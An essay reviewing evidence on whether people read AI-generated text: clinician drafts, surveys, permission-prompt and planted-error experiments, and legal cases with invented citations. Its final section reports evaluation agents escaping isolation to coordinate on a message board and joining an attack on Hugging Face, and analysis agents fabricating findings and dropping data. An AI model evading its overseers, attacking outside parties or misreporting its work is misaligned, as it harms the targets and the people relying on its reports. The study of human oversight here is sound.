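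In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only 43% of those replies, about a quarter of all the messages, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. In one example, the draft told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician wrote back with some sympathy, recognised which test the patient meant, and advised waiting until four weeks after the virus, which required reading the patient's message and thinking about it.

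These studies seem typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts much, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Clinicians therefore probably rarely sent a draft word for word.

Edits don't reliably show how much of a draft someone has read. Suppose a draft tells a patient that her blood test is normal and her dose should stay the same. One nurse opens the chart, confirms both statements and sends the draft unchanged. Another sends it unchanged without reading it. The software stores identical messages for both. A third nurse adds "Dear Mrs Jones" at the top and never reads the line about the dose. She would look like the most careful of the three on a measure such as edit distance, which counts the changes between the draft and the final text.

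A substantial edit is good evidence that someone read the edited part of a draft, but a lack of edits is only weak evidence that nobody read the draft. This problem will grow as drafts improve, because good drafts need no changes. A log full of unchanged drafts could come from attentive clinicians using excellent software or from clinicians who have stopped reading. To tell these apart, researchers have to plant errors and see who notices, as some laboratory tests with clinicians do.

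A written statement that someone reviewed a text does not prove that anyone did. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain. Its last line states that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named sender. The software added that line before the sender had reviewed or edited anything. The physician replaced the draft with a 59-word reply, but if she had sent the draft unchanged, the patient would have received the same statement.

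AI-written visit notes, which clinicians sign after an appointment, raise the same problem, but the messaging figures don't apply to them. The clinician was at the visit and can compare the note with her memory of it, so a quick check is more effective. But notes tend to be longer than messages, and the patient isn't waiting for them, so the check is easier to skip. This evidence doesn't show how often clinicians sign such notes unedited, and that rate wouldn't show how many notes they had read.

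### What people tell pollsters

The bleakest survey figure is probably from the accounting and consulting firm EY. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reported that only 24% of Americans, and 31% of people worldwide, say they review what AI produces. EY describes the result similarly. But the statement in the German slides of EY (2025) translates as "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability".

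That statement is about need, so people who read every answer and usually find it fine might disagree with it, and people who agree might be complaining about a task they skip. In the United States, 14% of respondents agreed with a companion statement about still having to put a lot of work into editing AI output, as did 19% worldwide. Together, the two items seem to measure how much trouble AI gives people more than how often they read its output.

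EY's *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025) reports a survey of 15,060 adults, not specifically workers, in 15 countries. EY's own research business, EY Sweeney, ran the survey in December 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 82% had knowingly used AI in the previous six months. EY's slides refer to "users" in one place and "respondents" in another, so it is unclear whether the 31% includes people who hadn't used AI. If it does, the share among users could be as high as 38%.

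In March and April 2026, the market research company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries on its own online platform and asked whether they agreed with the statement "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". In Germany, 15% agreed, and Ipsos counts 76% of Germans as checking the work.

| Country | EY: agree that they have to check | Ipsos: say they check |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27% | 76% |
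| United Kingdom | 25% | 74% |
| France | 23% | 73% |
| Canada | 28% | 77% |
| China | 40% | at most 48% |
| India | 40% | at most 37% |

(The figures for China and India are upper limits because Ipsos gives only the shares who don't check, which are 52% and 63%.)

The Ipsos figure for Germany is triple EY's from a year earlier because the two surveys used different wording, not because checking tripled. The Ipsos statement combines trust with not checking, so people who distrust AI will reject it whether or not they check anything, and people who never use AI may reject it too. This raises the Ipsos figure, while EY's wording lowers its figure.

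The country rankings also conflict, with China and India near the top for checking in one survey and at the top for not checking in the other. A likely explanation is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, which varies between countries. In India, 40% agreed that they have to check and 63% agreed that they don't. The two figures come from different samples, but they add up to more than 100%.

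In December 2025, Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, asked employed American adults how often they review AI output, through the survey platform Pollfish. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 40% said they review it every time, 25% most of the time, and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% said they usually trust it as it is. The last two groups make up the 35% who "rarely or only occasionally" review.

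It is odd to count the 17% as non-reviewers, because they have to look at the text to notice that something seems off, so they are probably skimming it. It is also unclear whether all 1,012 respondents answered the question about reviewing, or only the 40% who said they had used AI tools for work. If everyone answered, more than half were describing habits they had no occasion to form at work, and if only the users did, the results rest on about 400 people.

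The highest figure for not checking comes from a University of Melbourne survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. A research partnership between the university and the consulting firm KPMG Australia funds both researchers' positions or work. The 66% includes anyone who has ever done this, whether for one output in 500 or for all of them, so the share of output that goes unread could be almost anything.

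### Surveys about bad work

Other surveys cover the results of careless use. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks finished but doesn't do the job. In their survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40% had received some in the past month, and recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours on each case. The same team then surveyed 962 full-time desk workers, and about 53% admitted to sending AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. According to techtrenches.dev, the second study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and BetterUp, which sells coaching, paid for the data collection.

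Both figures concern the quality of the text, which is only loosely connected to whether the sender read it. An employee may read a poor report in full and send it anyway because it is due, or forward an excellent one unread. Recipients can see that a report is empty, but they have to guess whether a colleague wrote it without AI. One bad report can also go to a whole department, so the share of people who received workslop is weak evidence of how many people produce it.

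Two more surveys, both covered by the same blog, are about understanding. Glean, a software vendor, surveyed 6,000 workers for its 2026 Work AI Index, and 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. They may have read every word, but they can't answer for the work, and that matters as much to whoever receives it as whether they read it.

Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, of whom 58, or 18%, reported barriers to inspecting AI responses. One barrier was not knowing the subject well enough to check the responses, which more time and better intentions wouldn't fix. The other 82% did not necessarily inspect the output properly, because people can also skip a check without facing any barrier. Microsoft sells AI assistants, but this finding is not favorable to them.

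### Which way self-reports err

People probably overstate how much they check when they describe it themselves. Admitting to carelessness is uncomfortable even in an anonymous survey. In the Melbourne data, 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off its output as their own, so many already had something to hide at work. People also think they ought to check. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a survey of more than 18,000 people, seven in ten agreed that human oversight of AI remains essential.

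Memory probably biases the answers in the same direction, because people remember catching an invented statistic better than they remember the emails they let through without a thought. "Review" is also a loose term, and the manager who only skimmed her market report could honestly tell a pollster that she had reviewed it. Resume Now's figure of 40% for respondents who claim to review everything is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

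Complaints about other people's work may err the other way, because recipients can blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing. The survey wording explains much of both EY's 31% and Ipsos's 76%, so neither figure shows that respondents were confessing or boasting.

Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey counts people, but oversight depends on the share of outputs that are read. In a hypothetical office, nine employees each send 10 AI-written emails a month and read them all, while a tenth sends 210 and reads none. A survey would find that 10% of staff don't review AI output, but 210 of the 300 emails, or 70%, went out unread. In real offices, the people who send the most may also read the least, because someone who doesn't stop to read can send more. The accounts with the most merged changes on GitHub had the lowest rates of human review, and Claude Code's most frequent users are the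 most likely to approve everything automatically.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much AI-generated text goes unread in work other than coding. None of these logs and surveys contains such a figure, and a blogger at techtrenches.dev looked for one and found nothing. His post begins with a long Slack exchange between two colleagues in which every message was long and full of headings and bullet points, as if one man's Claude were answering the other's. The blogger suspected that neither man had read his messages before sending them, but could not prove it.

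## Experiments: what people catch when they do look

To find out whether reviewers would stop a bad output, researchers plant faults and see who notices.

Anthropic paid for a large test of this kind. In August 2026 it replaced Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, as the default on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for the change partly by reporting that people had approved 97% of the old prompts.

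That approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic concedes most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but it suspects many users were approving them by reflex.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

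Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. About 17% caught it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't track the same person as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the late group would have a larger share of careless testers, and that alone would produce some of the drop.

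Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on her company's customer database. The post gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still approve most of them.

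### Why people reject plans and wave commands through

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

Nobody planted faults in the plans, so the 39% is a rejection rate rather than a detection rate. It doesn't show that people read plans thirteen times as carefully as single commands. A user may reject a plan with nothing wrong in it because seeing it written down made her realise she wanted something else. Plans probably also deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

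Attention probably explains some of the difference, though. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. Permission prompts interrupt her dozens or hundreds of times a day. To judge a command that deletes a folder, she has to remember what is in the folder or stop and look. Nearly every time she looks, she finds temporary files, so after a week it seems reasonable not to look.

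According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

If attention is this scarce, a company makes better use of it by asking people to approve a few aims than hundreds of steps. But approving a plan covers only what the plan mentions. "Clean up the test data" may be a sensible plan, and the command that carries it out may still delete the wrong database.

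### Experts looking at planted errors

Physicians answering patients know the subject and probably care more about the outcome than testers reviewing commands in somebody else's project. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether each physician corrected these errors before "sending" the reply.

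On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and the average was barely above 13, so the four must have been about equally hard, and one unusually well-hidden mistake can't explain the result. In a survey, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

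Twenty people is a small sample. The measure also counts corrections, so a physician who noticed something odd but left it unchanged would count as having missed it.

*EduPanel* (2026), which describes a panel of AI models that scores videos of teaching, recorded experts' doubts directly. Researchers planted wrong scores among the correct ones and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and still only 55% of those that were off by four.

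### Watching the reviewer's eyes

Eye tracking can show where a reviewer looked before she missed something, which detection rates can't. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool, but people had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. Other participants saw each labelled passage without its label, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

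Labelling code as AI-generated made people look at it longer. They usually looked at one six-line passage for about 15 seconds, and the label added another 5. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. But the label did not change how far their eyes jumped between resting points, which Khojah and colleagues use to measure thoroughness because a shorter jump suggests line-by-line reading rather than skipping. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that they had only spent more time on it.

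That conclusion depends heavily on the jumps. The same paper cites a study by Chandrika and others in which longer looks at faulty code were associated with finding more faults, so the extra seconds may have helped. The experiment could have tested this, because the researchers had planted faults in all four files. But they told participants that performance would not be assessed, and they did not count the faults participants found.

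Twelve of the 32 people applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for clumsy style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager said he paid the labelled code little attention unless he had time to spare, but eye tracking showed that he spent more time on it than on the rest. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask people about their own checking.

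The label also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that instruction in their review. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to check that they matched. This is a sensible check, but it can't reveal errors in the instruction.

### What developers understand afterwards

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers two small programming tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant for help. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

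The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown, but they offer a plausible explanation, which is that developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. If that is right, correct AI output can weaken the skill people need to catch incorrect output, because it spares them the practice.

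Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and pasted in the results, and they averaged 39%. Two others produced work that would look almost identical in a code repository, but after the assistant wrote the code, they asked it questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%.

Those groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. Everyone was also told to work as fast as possible and received a flat fee of $150, which left little reason to study the code. Engineers whose company asks them to double their output face much the same pressure. But the quiz measured knowledge of Trio, and nobody tested whether the low scorers would approve a faulty pull request.

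### The rarer the fault, the more often people miss it

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

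In 1,000 searches, people would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the searches contained one, and 3 of 10 if only 1% did. Missed targets become about 12 times rarer when targets become 50 times rarer. If checking AI text works the same way, a better model would still reduce the number of faults that get through, but by a much smaller factor than it reduces the fault rate.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards, not only in students in laboratories. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays in front of her until she moves on. This makes research on the effect a closer match for reading text than the vigilance research Bainbridge relied on.

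Inattention may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Another explanation applies even to a reviewer whose attention never lapses. Suppose she does as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of faults and wrongly objected to 10% of sound items. About a quarter of the ratings in that experiment involved a planted error, and at that rate roughly six in ten of her objections would be right. If only 1% of items were faulty, she would catch about 4 faults in 1,000 items and raise 99 false alarms, and her colleagues would soon ask her to stop objecting.

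A reviewer's natural response is to object only when she is more certain. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, each item produces some level of suspicion, and the reviewer objects when it passes a threshold. Assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for faulty ones. If she raises her threshold until she objects to only 1% of sound items, her detection rate falls from 44% to about 12%, even though she is as able and attentive as before.

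Checking less when faults are rare can even be sensible. The rule is to check everything when

fault rate × cost of a missed fault > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to drafts based on companies' financial statements. If a full check takes 27 minutes and each missed error loses 10 hours, checking saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27 ÷ 600 minutes). The threshold is far lower for dangerous commands. If reading a command takes half a minute and a wiped database loses 200 hours, checking saves time even when only one command in 20,000 would wipe it. By this rule, skimming routine drafts can be excusable, but the tester's approval of the dangerous command is not.

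It is less certain whether the low-prevalence effect holds for AI-written text. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer, which checked more when told to expect more errors, but the paper warns that this shows nothing directly about people. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested 577 people with error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, but the participants were making diagrams, and the study measured how much they relied on the AI.

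| Who looked | What they looked at | Share with a fault | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers (Anthropic) | Commands from a coding agent | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Draft replies to patients | 22% | about 33% |
| Experts (*EduPanel*) | AI scores for teaching videos | about 25% | 44% |
| Participants (Wolfe and colleagues) | Visual searches | 1% | 70% |
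| The same experiment | Visual searches | 50% | 93% |

In the studies of AI output, people missed the rarest faults most often, as the effect predicts. That could easily be a coincidence, because the people, tasks and faults all differed between studies. Wolfe's participants caught 70% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, a far larger share than the physicians caught when faults appeared 22% of the time, so the kind of task must matter at least as much as rarity.

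The drop during Anthropic's sessions is closer to a test of the effect of rarity, since a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But she has also been working longer, and the data can't separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue.

### What has raised detection

Obvious remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Neither pairing two searchers nor forcing people to respond more slowly raised detection, which is discouraging for organisations that add a second approver or disable the "approve" button for thirty seconds. The only method that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also raised false alarms, but the result is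 an argument for planting errors in the text that reviewers check at work.

The evidence that people check more carefully when told they will be held accountable is weaker than commonly believed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems sometimes failed. Holding some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Only a later analysis found that pilots who felt accountable checked more, and those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with.

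*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) is more positive about accountability, but it too describes people who "perceived themselves as accountable". In some other laboratory studies, making people answer for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. So accountability may well help if people feel accountable, but a sentence in a company policy probably won't make them feel that way.

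Marking doubtful passages looks more promising. In a field experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and MIT, 140 Accenture researchers each wrote two executive summaries based on ChatGPT's output. One group saw apparently correct passages, possible errors and omissions highlighted, another saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that full highlighting helped people find errors and omissions but slowed them down.

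MIT Sloan describes the version with two kinds of highlighting as the best balance between accuracy and speed. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports better accuracy without a significant increase in time. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how much the highlighting helped.

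All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this to mean that people kept overestimating their ability to spot errors. The answers fit a simpler explanation, that highlighting shows people an error without teaching them to find the next one themselves. If so, the benefit depends entirely on the highlighter, and any fault it leaves unmarked can lead to an error of omission, as with the unflagged table on page 31.

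### How far the rates carry over to daily work

In some respects, laboratory conditions help reviewers perform better than they would at work. Participants know they are being watched, they have few items to check, and faults are common. In Biro's experiment, more than one draft in five was faulty, while breast screening in North America finds cancer in three or four women per thousand. People who search for rare things as a job can perform very poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

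In other respects, experiments are unfair to reviewers. A physician in a simulation has never met the patient and knows that no real patient will receive her reply. Researchers also choose the errors, and they have little reason to plant ones that everybody would catch. At work, an automated test or a colleague may still catch a fault that the reviewer misses.

People at work can also ignore the AI's output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. If they chose drafts without regard to errors and missed two thirds of the errors in those they used, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach a patient uncorrected. The real share is lower if clinicians tend to discard drafts that read oddly, and higher if faulty drafts are more convincing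 than the others.

The exact percentages therefore don't transfer, but they are a better starting point than an optimistic guess. In the earlier example, reviewers who noticed half of the faults they read caught 10 of the company's 50 faulty reports. They would catch about 9 if they performed as well as the *EduPanel* experts, about 7 if they performed as well as Biro's physicians, and 3 if they performed as well as Anthropic's testers.

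## Documented cases of unchecked output and who paid for them

Someone outside the organisation can still find a fault that reviewers miss, if they have a reason to check. These cases are messier than experiments, but they show who was supposed to read a text and who bore the consequences when nobody had. Most involve lawyers, because the opposing side gains by finding mistakes in a court filing, and the judge writes down what went wrong.

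### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can invent one with a convincing case name, court and date. Such an error is known as a hallucination. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with these errors. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. An entry may record only a warning, as the legal data company Vaquill points out, so the total is not a count of punishments.

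| Date in 2026 | Decisions in the database | From US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | more than 1,200 | about 800 |
| 17 May | 1,455 | not given |
| June | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| 10 October | 2,184 | 1,492 |

The April figures come from KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the June figures from The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and the October figures from Vaquill. Yet *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research in which the number of such cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if many of the new entries are older decisions that Charlotin found late.

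The leading American case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing the airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and when the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge was punishing their refusal to admit the error as well as the error itself.

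He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts. A lawyer must sign every filing, or the party must if she has no lawyer. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from the document certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation.

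A lawyer who signs a filing therefore vouches that she has made an inquiry, but doesn't guarantee that every line is correct. She hasn't necessarily broken the rule if she misreads a difficult decision despite taking care, but she has very little defence if she never opened it. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, told KIOS that lawyers have to read the cases an AI tool gives them before citing them. State courts take a similar view. In a California appeal covered in Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges fined a lawyer $7,500 for invented quotations and misstated cases, and held that he was responsible for the brief he had signed whether or not he had used AI.

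### Signing what a colleague wrote

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, a patent dispute in federal court in Kansas, five lawyers signed filings that one of them had prepared with ChatGPT. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, two of the others hadn't read them. A third had read them but not checked the citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case. A fourth had helped with the drafting and could have found the errors with a reasonable inquiry.

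Thyagarajan reports for the legal news site Bar & Bench that in February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson held that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11. She fined the two who hadn't read the filings $3,000 each and wrote that there had been "simply no oversight" by the many experienced lawyers on the case, although all five had nominally approved the filings. The laboratory finding that a second searcher doesn't raise detection looks less surprising when each person can assume that somebody else has checked.

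A year earlier, a judge in Wyoming had treated the same failure more lightly. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued after a hoverboard exploded in their home. A lawyer at the large firm Morgan & Morgan drafted a motion with the firm's in-house AI tool, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. His supervisor and another lawyer signed the motion, and the court concluded that neither had read it, according to LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the two signers $1,000 each.

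In a Louisiana case from May 2026, review failed because it covered only the first draft. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk caught several invented quotations in that draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

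Judges also sign drafts that other people prepare. A Mississippi judge whose law clerk had used an AI tool issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The trial court called the errors "clerical" and admitted that the draft should never have gone on the record. The plaintiffs had no part in writing the order, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled an injunction they had later won and moved the case to another judge. The appeals court also objected to the injunction's legal reasoning.

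Fines leave out much of the loss. Opponents have to search for decisions that don't exist, and clients pay for arguments that fail. In an Oregon case, a federal court made the lawyer bear some of these losses, ordering about $110,000 in penalties and costs. Such an order is far from typical. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000.

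### The English courts

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim against a London council, and the council's lawyers couldn't find them. She denied using AI to write the claim, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations. She and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay the council £2,000.

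The second was a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent a repeat, so it saw the problem as partly one of management.

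In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone in that position may never have decided to use AI, so a habit of opening every cited case is more useful than a policy on approved tools.

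### Reports and papers with references that do not exist

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version and disclosed in it that the team had used an OpenAI model.

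Both Deloitte and the department that commissioned the report had reason to read it closely before publication. Deloitte refunded the final instalment, so the public still paid for most of the work. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but if the recommendations did not depend on the references, readers can reasonably ask why the report included them.

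Academic papers have more assigned readers than consulting reports, since several reviewers look at each submission. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned the roughly 4,800 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025 after peer review. In January 2026 it reported about 100 invented references in some 50 of those papers, or about 1% of them.

Although GPTZero had a product to advertise, its count is more informative than a list of scandals because it covered every accepted paper, not only those that had already aroused suspicion. As the conference pointed out, a wrong reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. The count suggests that nobody who wrote or reviewed the papers with wrong references looked up every reference, but it can't show how much of the rest they read.

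### Text sent to the public with no human reader

A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually doesn't intend for anyone to read the answers before customers do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on its website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and he took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia with a screenshot of the chat.

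Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's reasoning applies to every customer who receives the same wrong answer, but most would have no screenshot, and many would not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

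In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found that it was wrong and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and partly because Walters had suffered no damage. So the only person who read the output critically was its recipient, and his checking helped OpenAI.

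The same year, a court in Hamburg issued a provisional order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false public statement about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The law and facts of these cases differ too much to support a general rule, but a disclaimer seems to protect a company better when its chatbot answers one sceptical professional than when it posts publicly or answers a customer's question about the company's own prices.

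### Messages that nobody was meant to read

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them came together on an improvised message board, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

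The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 63,000 of these were ordinary messages. If they averaged twenty words, one person could read them in about fifteen days, at the pace of 86,400 words a day used earlier. But METR found the messages hard to interpret without their context, which was in the agents' transcripts. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 45 working years to read them all.

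OpenAI staff knew about an earlier message board before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and moved to a fresh system, which erased the board's messages.

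The main board started on 8 July. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, about a week after the attack had wound down, and METR later analysed that copy. Somebody may have looked at the board sooner. The problem on 27 June was judgement more than access, because staff knew that agents were talking to each other but underestimated what it meant.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then had six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Matching that rate would take 1.25 million people, each reading 240 words a minute.

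The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. At 300 words a page, one person would need about three and a half days to read a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could and found serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. In one write-up, an agent did not say outright that the conduct it described was plainly deceptive.

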